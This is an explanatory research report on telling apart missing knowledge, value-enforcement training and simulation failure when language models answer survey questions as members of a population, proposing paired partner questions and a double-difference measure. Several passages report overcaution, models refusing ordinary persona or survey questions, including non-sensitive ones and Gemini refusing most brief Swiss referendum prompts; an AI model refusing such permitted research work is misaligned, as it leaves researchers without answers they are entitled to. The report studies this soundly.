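# Can't or Won't: Telling Missing Knowledge from Value Enforcement When a Language Model Misrepresents a Population

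## Why do two different failures produce the same wrong answer?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train most models further to follow instructions and behave as the developers want. Researchers in social science and market research have started to use these models as stand-ins for people. They name a population, such as Libyans or American Democrats, and ask the model to answer a survey question as a member of it. Often a real survey or vote on the same question already exists, so anyone can check how far off the model is, but it is harder to find out why.

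Interviewers for the World Values Survey, an academic survey with large representative samples in 120 countries and territories, ask people whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Libyan respondents averaged 1.1, so at least 85% must have chosen 1. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) told a version of OLMo, a family of open models, to imagine being Libyan and answer the same question. The model declined to answer. Other models accept views that most of the population rejects. In another example from the paper, 84% of people answered No to a question, but the model put 99.9% of its probability on Yes.

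An evaluator who sees only that output might explain it by ignorance. A model that has read little about Libyan opinion will probably give its default answer, the one it gives when nobody names a population. On this topic, at least one recent model's default is acceptance. In a debate experiment in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra settled on "morally acceptable" as its own survey answer. A model that lacks this knowledge may instead reply that it has no data on Libya. Ignorance does seem to cause such non-answers. Zahraei and colleagues found 71 questions that models often refused although the topics were not sensitive, and attributed the refusals to missing capability.

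The other explanation is training. If a developer has trained a model not to write text that condemns gay people, that training also discourages a truthful answer in the voice of a typical Libyan. The model may have learned exactly what Libyans told the survey and still refuse to answer, or express acceptance in the Libyan's voice. Both explanations therefore predict the same two outputs, so observing either output doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

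Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, faced this problem with five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They asked each model ten values questions without naming a country and placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of national values. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.00 from Libya. They offered three possible causes for the models' general lean towards Western values (English prompts, a skewed training corpus, the values of a US-based development team) but had no way to choose among them. When they told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer as a Libyan, it would not answer some of the questions, and the cause of that is equally unclear from the result.

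Comparisons across countries show a similar ambiguity. In the survey data behind *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), homosexuality is one of the topics countries disagree on most, yet two of the models, Qwen and BLOOM, rank it among those they agree on most. A model would give much the same answer for every country if it had not learned about national differences, or if it had a trained position that overrode them.

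Correct answers can also mislead us about what a model knows. GPT-4o's default answers nearly matched Finland's, but when Tao and colleagues told the model to answer as someone born and living in Finland, the distance grew from 0.20 to 2.43. The first match was probably a coincidence that reflected little knowledge of Finns.

### The failures and their names

The *target question* is the question on which the model fails to give the population's known answer. In a *capability failure*, the model gets the target question wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge of the population. In a *value-enforcement failure*, the model has that knowledge, but training towards certain values keeps it from giving the answer.

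A third possible cause, unrelated to values, is *simulation failure*, in which the model knows the population's answers but cannot reproduce them when it answers as the population's members, whatever the topic. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) showed this by telling a model a biased coin's probability of heads and asking it to simulate a flip. The probabilities that the model gave to heads and tails were far from the stated ones. The same model came much closer when asked to state the odds. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the error, because the prompt included the probability, and neither does value enforcement, because developers don't train models to enforce values about coin flips.

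Simulation failure is easy to mistake for value enforcement. In both, the model can give a correct *description* (a direct estimate of how the population answered, usually in percentages) and then a wrong *persona answer* (an answer given as if by a member of the population). In the Libyan case, Zahraei and colleagues asked the same OLMo model how an average Libyan would respond, and it answered 1. That makes ignorance unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since a crude stereotype of Libya would also yield a 1. Simulation failure and value enforcement both remain possible. A model that was merely bad at simulation would be unlikely to refuse, but it could willingly give a wrong answer.

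The literature has no settled names for these failures. Zahraei and colleagues use *suppression* for cases where the model has an accurate picture of the population but a trained block keeps it out of the output, and *representational bias* for cases where the picture itself diverges from the survey. The second term is broader than capability failure, since a model's picture could be wrong because training on values distorted it, not only because the relevant text was missing from the training data. When Zahraei and colleagues sort questions, they also count those the model answers readily but wrongly as representational bias, so that group would include willing answers that merely follow the model's own values.

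Meister and colleagues call the gap between knowing a distribution and simulating it the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses *estimation* for what this report calls description and *emulation* for persona answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Pluralism Evaluation Framework* names two symptoms, "geocultural tunnel vision" (defaulting to Western norms) and "monolithic refusals" (shutting down discussion of complex topics). Either symptom could come from missing knowledge or from training.

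### What counts as the real answer

Diagnosing any of these failures requires a trustworthy record of what the population thinks. To compare countries, most researchers use the World Values Survey, sometimes merged with its European counterpart; the merged data cover 112 countries and territories. For groups within the United States, they usually use the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Each of its polls reaches thousands of people, and Pew publishes weights that correct for over- or under-represented groups. Referendums are a third source. An official count has no sampling error, but it records only the views of people who voted, on one wording of the question and on one day.

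A dataset can cover many countries without describing them well. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) relies on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, where on average 70% of a society's respondents were students and the mean age was 28. On three values that could be compared with nationally representative data, the correlations across societies ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. These correlations are fairly high, but a model whose answer to one question differs from the sample's may still be right about the country.

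Grief-Albert and colleagues tested models on Pew answers from 2019, but the models' training text ran into 2024 and 2025. If opinion changed in between, a model could mispredict the survey answers while describing more recent public opinion correctly. Respondents also sometimes tell interviewers what sounds acceptable, which makes the human data less accurate. An evaluator who doesn't check for these problems may diagnose a failure the model doesn't have.

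Even a good survey rarely yields one correct answer, because people disagree and a model that represents them must reproduce the distribution of their answers. Some studies simplify this by treating the majority's choice as correct. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) does so, and in one of its examples about 89% of American respondents chose "Very important", so the simplification loses little. On a question that splits 55 to 45, it would ignore the answers of nearly half the respondents.

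*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and that its approval of Joe Biden came out at about 99%. Judged by majority answers alone, the model would seem highly representative of Democrats, but real Democrats disagree with one another much more than that. Researchers who want the full distribution of answers can ask the model for it directly. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) gives the model a country, a year and the question on homosexuality, and asks for ten probabilities, one for each point of the scale.

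### Measuring the distance

A common measure of the error is *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two answer distributions. If p is the share of the population that chose each option and q is the model's share, then

TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where the sum runs over the options. Say 80% of people answer No and 20% answer Yes, while the model's answers come out at 10% No and 90% Yes. The difference on No is 0.70, the difference on Yes is 0.70, the sum is 1.40, and half of that is 0.70. In plain terms, 70 of every 100 model answers would have to change sides to match the public. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical and 1 means that they do not overlap at all.

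Grief-Albert and colleagues used 59 four-option Pew questions on economics. Splitting the answers evenly among the options, which takes no knowledge of the population, gave an average distance of 0.271. Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions averaged 0.142 (it is Anthropic's early 2026 model). In the 80/20 example, an even split would score 0.30, so a model that scores 0.70 does much worse than an even split.

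A model that doesn't know the population's view can also get such a score. It has no particular reason to spread its answers evenly and may fall back on a confident default. If that default happens to oppose the population's view, the distance will be just as large, so the score doesn't prove that the model knows the truth and is avoiding it.

Total variation ignores the order of answers on a scale, as Santurkar and colleagues point out. If everyone in a survey answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" and a model that always answers "Not at all" both have a distance of 1, although the first is closer. The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for order by measuring how far along the scale each answer has to move to match the survey. On a four-point scale, that is one step for the first model and three for the second. The problem does not arise for questions with two options.

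### Where knowledge enters and where a block can form

Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict text from an enormous collection, which produces a *base model*. Most of the model's information about a population's opinions probably comes from this stage, through news reports, forum arguments, published polls and other text. Grief-Albert and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. When they asked three base models to estimate Pew answer distributions, the estimates were at least as accurate as the even split in most settings.

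Further training then turns the base model into a *post-trained model*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers show the model example requests with the responses they want. In *preference optimization*, they give it pairs of responses, with one marked as better, and training makes the better kind more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces responses, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score well. A block on an answer can form at any of these stages if the examples, preferences or scores favour declining a topic or taking one side of it. For example, the OLMo model that declined to answer as a Libyan had been through only supervised fine-tuning.

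The two failures do not correspond neatly to stages of training. Pretraining text has its own slants, which no developer chose. Later training can also make knowledge easier to retrieve. In two of the three model pairs that Grief-Albert and colleagues compared, the post-trained version gave more accurate descriptions than its base model, and in the third the two were about equally accurate.

The first studies of survey simulation disagreed about what a model could do. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, thousands of short life stories drawn from real respondents to American surveys, including the American National Election Studies, and collected its answers as "silicon samples". They reported that the right life story could draw out the response patterns of many different subgroups, which they called *algorithmic fidelity*. In one test,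 GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe a political party, and human judges thought a person had written 61.2% of the model's lists and 61.7% of the human lists. A few months later, Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 Pew questions to nine models. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback represented the American public less well than its base models did, and telling a model which group to answer for brought only modest gains. Neither study was designed to separate what a model did not know from what its training kept it from saying.

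### Why the cause matters

The two failures call for different repairs. A model that lacks knowledge of Libya needs new training text or survey results in the prompt, and rewording the question won't help. When training blocks an answer, it is better to change the wording of the question or the preference data, as Zahraei and colleagues argue from their work on 16 countries. The developer may also decide to keep the block. The Collective Intelligence Project makes this distinction when it separates a model's capability to represent a view from the policy on when it should do so. But a developer can only make that decision if it knows the block exists. A developer that mistakes the Libyan refusal for ignorance will pay for more Libyan data, train the model on it, and may well get the same refusal.

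## Which pairs of questions separate the two failures, and what does each result imply?

The developer could avoid that mistake by asking the model a few more questions before buying any data. Each new question, called a *partner question*, should differ from the one the model got wrong in only one respect. For example, if the error disappears when only the topic changes, the topic probably contributed to the error.

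In the Libyan case, the target question is whether homosexuality is justifiable, which the model has to answer as a Libyan. This is a *charged question*, meaning that safety or value training is likely to have targeted its topic. Four partner questions help explain a failure on it, though none is enough alone.

### Four partners for one target

The *description partner* keeps the group and the topic but, instead of asking for a persona answer, asks the model to estimate what percentage of Libyans would choose each point from 1 to 10. An accurate estimate suggests that the model has the knowledge it failed to use in the persona answer, although a stereotype can also be accurate by chance. An evaluator should therefore include some questions on which a group's real answer goes against its stereotype.

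The *neutral partner* keeps the group and the persona format but changes the topic to one that training is unlikely to have targeted. For example, the evaluator might ask the model, still answering as a Libyan, whether work should always come before spare time. If the model gets this right and the question on homosexuality wrong, it can evidently answer as a Libyan on some topics, so a general inability to simulate people is a poor explanation for the wrong answer.

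The *other-group partner* keeps the question and the persona format but changes the group to one whose real answer differs. An evenly divided country is more informative than one where most people accept homosexuality, because a default answer in either direction would be wrong for it. If acceptance is the model's default, the model could answer correctly for an accepting country without using any information about that country, and success would show only that training hasn't stopped it from answering this question in persona altogether. If the model reproduces the even division but not the Libyan answers, it can adapt to a country on this topic. Then either it knows too little about Libya or training blocks only strong condemnation, and the description partner for Libya helps to decide which. If the model gives every country the same answer, all three failures remain possible.

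The *agreeing partner* is another charged question in the voice of a Libyan, but on a topic where most Libyans hold the model's default view. Domestic violence might be suitable, if the survey shows that Libyans condemn it. If the model refuses this question too, training probably discourages it from speaking as a Libyan on sensitive topics, whatever the answer would be. If it answers correctly, any block must be narrower than that. A correct answer is weak evidence of anything else, because a model that doesn't know Libyan opinion would also get it right by giving its default. If the model answers readily but wrongly, a stereotype of Libyans or poor simulation is a likelier cause than value training, since there is no reason to expect value training to push a model away from its own default.

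### Reading the results

The target, the description partner and the neutral partner provide most of the diagnosis.

| Description, charged topic | Persona answer, neutral topic | Persona answer, charged topic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong or refused | Value enforcement |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Simulation failure |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Missing knowledge |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous: ignorance of the topic, or enforcement that reaches descriptions too |
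| Refused | Right or wrong | Wrong or refused | Unclear, because the model's knowledge is unknown |
| Wrong | Right or wrong | Right | Perhaps missing knowledge, hidden by a default that happens to match |

An evaluator should decide what counts as right before looking at the results. One reasonable rule is that the model's distribution must be clearly closer to the survey's than either an even split or the model's own default is.

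Diagnosing value enforcement requires both correct answers. The correct description indicates that the model has the knowledge, and the correct in-persona answer on a neutral topic indicates that it can use its knowledge of this group to answer as a member. The cause is then something about the charged topic, but it might not be training. For example, people may rarely write about the topic in the first person, which would make it harder to imitate. To diagnose the OLMo model that refused to answer as a Libyan, an evaluator would still need its answers as a Libyan on neutral topics.

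Skipping the neutral question in a pair is risky because simulation failure is common and easy to mistake for value enforcement. The opposite mistake is also possible, because when both persona answers are wrong, value enforcement may be adding to the error on the charged topic, and a table that only marks answers right or wrong can't show that.

If all the model's answers are wrong, missing knowledge is the simplest explanation. Asking the model to describe the neutral topic provides a further check. If the description is accurate, the model knows something about Libyans, and its wrong answer on that topic in persona probably comes from poor simulation. It may still lack knowledge of the charged topic.

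A result where only the neutral persona answer is right is ambiguous because training could distort descriptions as well as persona answers. A developer that discourages a model from attributing unpleasant views to a nationality may also make its estimates too generous. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. It asked the instruction-tuned models for percentages, so those results are descriptions. Even the five best models did extremely badly, often worse than guessing an even split, on data about Machiavellian traits, belief in conspiracies and how funny people found certain jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment may keep models from simulating views that go against social norms. That may explain the first two results, but taste in jokes is hard to predict anyway. GPT-4.1 also scored 61.9 out of 100 on a dataset about right-wing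 authoritarianism, far above its average of 34.55, so training doesn't spoil every description of an unpopular outlook.

If the model refuses to give a description, the cause is as unclear as when it refuses in persona. Rewording the request for the percentages may produce an estimate, and if it does, the evaluator can use the other rows of the table.

A model could describe a group wrongly but still give the right persona answer if its default happens to match the group's real answer, as GPT-4o's did with Finland. The other-group partner is a good check for this. If the persona answer stays the same for a group with a different real answer, the model was probably giving its default both times.

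### Turning the pattern into a number

Results are rarely just right or wrong, and one model can have several problems at once. The *double difference* below is one way to estimate how much of the persona error is specific to charged topics. It is an illustration made for this text, not an established measure.

The evaluator needs four errors, each of them a total variation distance averaged over many questions: persona answers and descriptions on charged topics, and the same two on neutral topics. Then

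double difference = (charged persona − charged description) − (neutral persona − neutral description)

The first bracket is the extra error a model makes on charged topics when it answers in persona. Some of that error has nothing to do with values, since a model may lose accuracy whenever it answers as someone else. The second bracket uses neutral topics to estimate this ordinary loss, and subtracting it leaves the part that needs another explanation. Economists call this method *difference in differences* and use it to estimate the effect of a policy.

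Here are three invented models that all make the same error on the charged persona questions.

| Invented model | Charged persona | Charged description | Neutral persona | Neutral description | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Model A describes the population well on both charged and neutral topics, but when it answers in persona it loses 0.33 on charged topics and 0.10 on neutral ones. About 0.10 of the charged gap therefore looks like ordinary simulation error, and the remaining 0.23 is consistent with value enforcement.

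Model B loses about the same small amount by answering in persona on either kind of topic (0.07 and 0.06), so better persona prompts would help it very little. Its main problem is that its descriptions are poor on both kinds of topic, which points to missing knowledge of the group.

Model C has the same double difference as Model B but a different problem, simulation failure. It describes the group well on both kinds of topic but does more than 0.30 worse whenever it answers as a member. The double difference alone can't distinguish B from C, so evaluators also need to report the description errors.

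A low double difference doesn't rule out value enforcement either. A fourth model might have errors of 0.45, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, in the same order, which give a double difference of −0.05. This model does well on neutral topics and badly on charged ones in both formats, which is the ambiguous pattern from the table. If training has distorted the description as much as the persona answer, subtracting one error from the other removes the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

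Grief-Albert and colleagues measured both errors for three post-trained models on their Pew questions about economics. Qwen3-14B had a persona error of 0.458 and a description error of 0.213, a gap of 0.245. The gap was 0.242 for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and 0.087 for the smaller Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Economic questions can divide people politically, but safety training does not usually target them. A gap of 0.24 on charged questions would therefore be no evidence of value enforcement in either of the two larger models, because each has about the same gap on economics.

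If the evaluator drops refusals, a model that refuses nine times out of ten and answers accurately the tenth time will appear to have almost no error. One solution is to count refusal as an extra answer option that no survey respondent chose, so that a model that refuses 60% of the time has an error of at least 0.60. This combines refusals and inaccurate answers in one figure, so it's better to publish the refusal rate separately as well.

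### How a bad match produces a false verdict

The double difference depends on the assumption that, without value enforcement, answering in persona would reduce the model's accuracy as much on the charged questions as on the neutral ones. This is plausible only if the two sets are otherwise alike.

If human answers are more evenly split on one question in a pair than on the other, a simulation failure can look like value enforcement. Suppose a model describes every population to within 0.05, but always gives the majority's choice when it answers in persona, whatever the topic. It has a simulation failure and no value enforcement. An evaluator tests it on a charged question that splits people 55 to 45 and a neutral question that splits them 95 to 5. The persona error is 0.45 on the charged question and 0.05 on the neutral one, so the double difference is 0.40. By that measure, the model shows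 more value enforcement than Model A. With a neutral question that also splits people 55 to 45, the double difference would be 0.

The same mistake can hide real enforcement. Suppose 95% of a group condemn something, but training pulls the model's persona answers to an even split, an error of 0.45. The evaluator compares this with a neutral question on which the group splits 55 to 45 and the model always gives the majority's answer. That error is also 0.45, so if the model describes the group equally well on both questions, the two errors cancel.

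How much people disagree also affects how well a model describes them. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by *normalized entropy*, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when answers divide evenly. Instruction tuning improved scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 (roughly a 76-to-24 split on a two-option question) and became a loss on the most divided questions. They read the base models' answers from their internal probabilities but asked the tuned models for percentages, so some of the change may come from the method. Even so, it would be unwise to compare a charged question that divides people with a neutral one on which everyone agrees.

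Hu and colleagues' score corrects for spread instead of matching on it. It divides a model's error by the error of an even split, so that 0 means no better than an even split and 100 means perfect. Applied to the single questions above, that correction would make things worse. On the neutral 95-to-5 question, the even split is off by 0.45, and the model's error is about a ninth of that. On the charged question, the even split is off by only 0.05, and the model's error is nine times as large. Hu and colleagues largely avoid this problem by dividing by an average over each dataset, but an evaluator with a few dozen questions is better off pairing questions with a similar spread.

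*The distance between the model's default and the group's answer* should also be similar for both questions. Zahraei and colleagues give "How important is family in your life?" as an example of a benign question, but it would be a poor neutral partner for the Libyan target. Most people presumably say that family is very important, and so would a model with no persona. A model that ignored every persona instruction would then look right on the neutral topic and wrong on the charged one. If it also described Libyan views on homosexuality correctly, an evaluator using the table would mistake this simulation failure for value enforcement. The question about work and spare time would be a better partner if Libyans answer it differently from the model's default. An evaluator can check these distances by asking both questions without naming a population.

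A published dataset has a similar trap. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) had seven models, three of them versions of GPT-3.5, rate the potential harm of 160 claims as men and as women. Some claims were about divisive topics such as abortion, and others were comprehension checks such as "A circle is round", on which men and women should agree. GPT-4 showed no gender difference on the checks and a difference of only 0.07 points on abortion. The human difference on abortion was about 0.95 points, inferred from how far each model's difference was from it.

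GPT-4 was therefore right on the neutral topic and wrong on the charged one. A model that gave both genders the same rating for everything would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that training had stopped GPT-4 from attributing different views on abortion to men and women. Distinguishing the two explanations would require including some neutral claims on which men and women disagree by nearly a point. Neumann and colleagues designed their checks to screen out unsuitable models with little effort, not to find causes, and the checks worked well for that purpose. None of the seven models produced both expected results.

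*Coverage in text* is harder to match because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a model was trained on. People have polled and argued about abortion and homosexuality for decades, while a neutral survey question about work may have appeared in few places. If the training data contains more about the charged topic, the model's descriptions for that topic will be better, and the double difference may rise without any enforcement. The evaluator can partly correct for this by choosing neutral questions from topics that the press and pollsters also cover heavily, then keeping only pairs with similar description errors. However, this filter would also remove cases where enforcement had affected the descriptions.

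The questions in a pair can also differ in type. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 59 groups of survey questions into three types: what people ought to do, how they see the world (whether elections are fair, for example), and what they do themselves (such as how often they attend religious services). If all the charged questions are about what people ought to do and all the neutral ones are about habits, a model that is bad at moral judgments in general will seem to be enforcing values on the charged topics. An evaluator could use these categories to keep the type constant within each pair.

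Both questions in a pair should also use the same language and give the same amount of background information. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that Gemini refused Swiss referendum questions 98% of the time with a brief German prompt and 13% of the time with full context. When the second question asks about another group, that group should be of the same kind as the target group. Models in Hu and colleagues' tests lost an average of 9.91 points when they simulated people by religious practice but only 1.24 by gender, so comparing Libyans with another nationality is safer than comparing them with devout Catholics.

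### How many questions and how many runs

One pair of questions isn't enough for a diagnosis, because any two questions differ in more ways than an evaluator can control. The double difference has to be calculated from averages over many questions, with an interval showing how much the result depends on which questions were used.

*Resampling* provides such an interval. The evaluator draws charged questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and does the same for the neutral questions. Each question's persona error and description error stay together, as do any matched charged and neutral questions. The evaluator then recalculates the double difference, repeats the procedure a few thousand times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Grief-Albert and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions to put intervals around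 their average errors.

The intervals can be wide when there are few questions. Suppose the persona-minus-description gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20. With ten charged and ten neutral questions, the interval extends about 0.18 on either side of the estimate. Model A's 0.23 would be barely distinguishable from zero, and a true effect of 0.10 would be missed. With 29 charged and 47 neutral questions, as in Zahraei and colleagues' most and least sensitive groups, the interval extends about 0.09 on either side.

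Persona answers also need repeated runs, because each run usually gives a single choice and too few runs create error by chance. If a population divides evenly on a two-option question and the model's persona answers would too in the long run, 20 runs will still show an average error of about 0.09, and 100 runs about 0.04. Descriptions don't have this problem because the model states the whole distribution at once. A small number of runs therefore exaggerates the persona gap, especially on questions that divide people. More runs reduce this noise, but they don't make up for having too few questions.

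### Where the test comes from

The idea of comparing related questions seems to have no single origin. The Collective Intelligence Project distinguishes capability from policy, but the draft of its Pluralism Evaluation Framework has no paired questions. The project proposes to score a model's response to each scenario against a detailed rubric, so a low score could come from either failure.

Another of the project's evaluations, *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, comes closer. An evaluator gives the model a demographic profile and some of the group's real survey results, such as the share who found emotional bonds with pets acceptable. The model then predicts the percentages for a question it hasn't seen. This is like the description question in a pair, with survey results added to help the model, but there is no persona answer to compare it with. A model could score highly and still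 refuse to speak for the group, or speak for it badly. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of 2025, covers this evaluation and Weval, the project's platform for building evaluations, but mentions no final version of the pluralism framework.

Zahraei and colleagues come closest to the full design. They divided 864 survey questions into 47 benign, 788 moderate and 29 sensitive ones, and asked each with no identity, in persona and as a question about the average member of a nationality. This supplies all four cells of the double difference, although the answers about the average person are single values, not percentages. They didn't calculate the double difference, but used a simpler measure, the *safety tax*, which is the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the refusal rate on benign ones. For instruction-tuned models it was 23.9% minus 12.4%, or 11.5 points. The subtraction removes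 a model's general tendency to refuse, but it doesn't detect models that answer willingly and wrongly.

Their results also suggest keeping the charged set narrow. They chose the 29 sensitive questions themselves, then had three AI models rate all 864 for sensitivity, which produced a wider set of 222. Averaged over the added questions, one of their main effects disappeared. They think this is because safety training targets a few specific topics rather than sensitive matters in general. If so, adding mildly controversial questions to the charged set will make any enforcement harder to detect.

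### Personalization, personas and forecasts

Changing the prompt can change the result even when the questions stay the same. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic in Egypt, Spanish in Mexico and Hindi in India. They wrote each question in four ways, one of which named no country. In the *personalization* version, the user said which country they were from. The *persona* version was an instruction to answer as if the model were from that country, and the *forecasting* version was a question about how someone from there would answer.

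A factual question should have the same answer whether it is about the user, the persona or a third person. Wedgwood and colleagues give the example of whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive. When the question is about values, the three versions are different requests. Telling a model where the user comes from doesn't instruct it to answer like the user's compatriots, so personalization can't replace either the persona answer or the description in the paired test.

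The errors below run from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered answers, they are Wasserstein distances, so they aren't directly comparable with the total variation figures above.

| Model | Personalization error | Persona error | Forecasting error | Answered in persona | Answered as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
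| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 | 86.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 | 96.6% | 96.3% |

Forecasts were more accurate than persona answers for three of the four models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better with forecasts in all 13 combinations of language and country, and Qwen did in 11. Claude did better with forecasts in 7, and its average errors on the two tasks were practically equal.

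Gemini often refused when a prompt mentioned a country, especially in Arabic, and it left more forecasting questions unanswered than persona questions. So models sometimes withhold descriptions as well as persona answers. Gemini's forecasting and persona errors were also measured on different sets of questions. If it skipped the forecasting questions it would have got wrong, its measured forecasting error is too low.

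The gaps between persona and forecast are small, 0.043 at most, perhaps partly because of the study's design. It has 21,008 responses, one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model. A single choice can't reproduce a divided population. If people split 60 to 40 on a two-option question, even the best single answer has an error of 0.40. That limit applies equally to the persona answer and the forecast, which leaves less room for them to differ. All four versions of the forecasting prompt also ended by telling the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if unsure. This is a flaw in a forecasting prompt because it can lead the model to give its own opinion. Asking for percentages would probably have revealed more of what the models know.

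The results by topic don't fit a simple explanation based on value enforcement. GPT-5.4's forecasts improved most over its default answers on religion and science, by 0.187, and Qwen's second-largest improvement was on gender and inclusion, by 0.090. Qwen's forecasts on trust and institutions were slightly worse than its defaults. If training had distorted descriptions of charged topics, gender should be among the difficult ones. But the size of an improvement depends on how far the default was from the survey. When the default is already close, forecasting can improve accuracy only slightly and may even reduce it, and Qwen's forecasts for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were further from the survey than its defaults.

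Wedgwood and colleagues didn't sort their questions into charged and neutral ones, so the study can't separate value enforcement from simulation failure. Their categories would allow a rough attempt, treating the 11 questions on gender and inclusion as charged and the 13 on work and economic conditions as neutral. With so few questions and one run of each, this comparison could detect only a very large effect.

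## Why can a model describe a group's opinions yet fail to answer as its members?

A model can describe a distribution of answers yet fail to reproduce it, even on tasks that involve no opinions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. So a model that forecasts a group's answers well but gives them badly in persona is not necessarily suppressing answers it could give.

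As with the biased coin, value enforcement can't explain this result. But if A and B had been two opinions about homosexuality, an evaluator could easily have blamed value enforcement.

### Three ways to read a distribution

Evaluators can get a distribution from a model by asking for percentages, collecting many single answers, or reading its internal probabilities. These methods often give different distributions, even for the same question and group.

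Asking a model for *stated percentages* produces a description of the group. Writing "A: 70%, B: 30%" requires knowledge of the figures but doesn't require a random choice between the answers.

With *repeated sampling*, the evaluator asks for one answer, repeats the request many times and counts the results. Simulated surveys usually collect persona answers this way. Each call excludes the earlier answers, so the model can't switch to B because it has already given A 70 times.

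A model generates those answers from *next-token probabilities*. Before writing each token, which is a word or part of a word, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the model has to reply with a single letter, the evaluator can read the probabilities of A and B from one call, provided the developer makes them available.

When the reply is only a letter, these probabilities should match the results of repeated sampling, because software draws each reply at random according to them. They stop matching if the model writes out its reasoning first, or if the evaluator changes the *temperature*, which controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make the other tokens more likely to be picked.

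The percentages a model states need not match the other two readings. For A to come up in 70% of calls, the model's internal probability of A has to be 0.70. But a model that has learned to give the best reply may respond to the information that A is more common by putting nearly all its probability on A, the best single guess. In the test by Jang and colleagues, telling GPT-4o about the 70/30 target raised the natural logarithm of its odds of A over B from 6.50 to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one.

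A higher temperature can't repair this. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds, so getting from 14.75 to odds of 70 to 30 would take

T = 14.75 / ln(70/30) ≈ 17

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, and at that setting A would still be about 1,600 times as likely as B.

Meister and colleagues also tried a variant of sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in one reply. Here it can see its earlier answers and balance them, and on the biased coin this worked much better than next-token probabilities. On survey questions it was still less accurate than stated percentages for all five models in their ranking. Their *knowledge-to-simulation gap* is the proportion by which the error grows:

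gap = (error of the 30 answers ÷ error of the stated percentages) − 1

Averaged over three datasets, the gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Claude Opus, whose error rose from 0.226 to 0.325. Some of the gap may come from the short sequence, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

Next-token probabilities did worse again. GPT-4's were 0.550 away from the surveys on average, compared with 0.229 for its stated percentages and 0.363 for an even split. So the measured gap between persona answer and description can depend heavily on how the evaluator reads the persona answer.

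### Why a model keeps giving the same answer

These models fail partly because they are bad at choosing at random. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

They then tried eight prompts in which they asked for one answer per call, on five tasks like the 70/30 one. In some, they told the model about its own bias or asked it to reason step by step, but none of the eight prompts brought the average error below 0.43. When they used two other prompts to ask for the whole distribution in one reply, the average error was 0.03 for each.

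One of the eight prompts told GPT-4o to pick a random number between 0 and 1, answer A if the number was below 0.70, and otherwise answer B. Uniformly random numbers would have produced A about 70% of the time, but the numbers GPT-4o picked averaged 0.46 and never went above 0.65, so the rule gave A every time.

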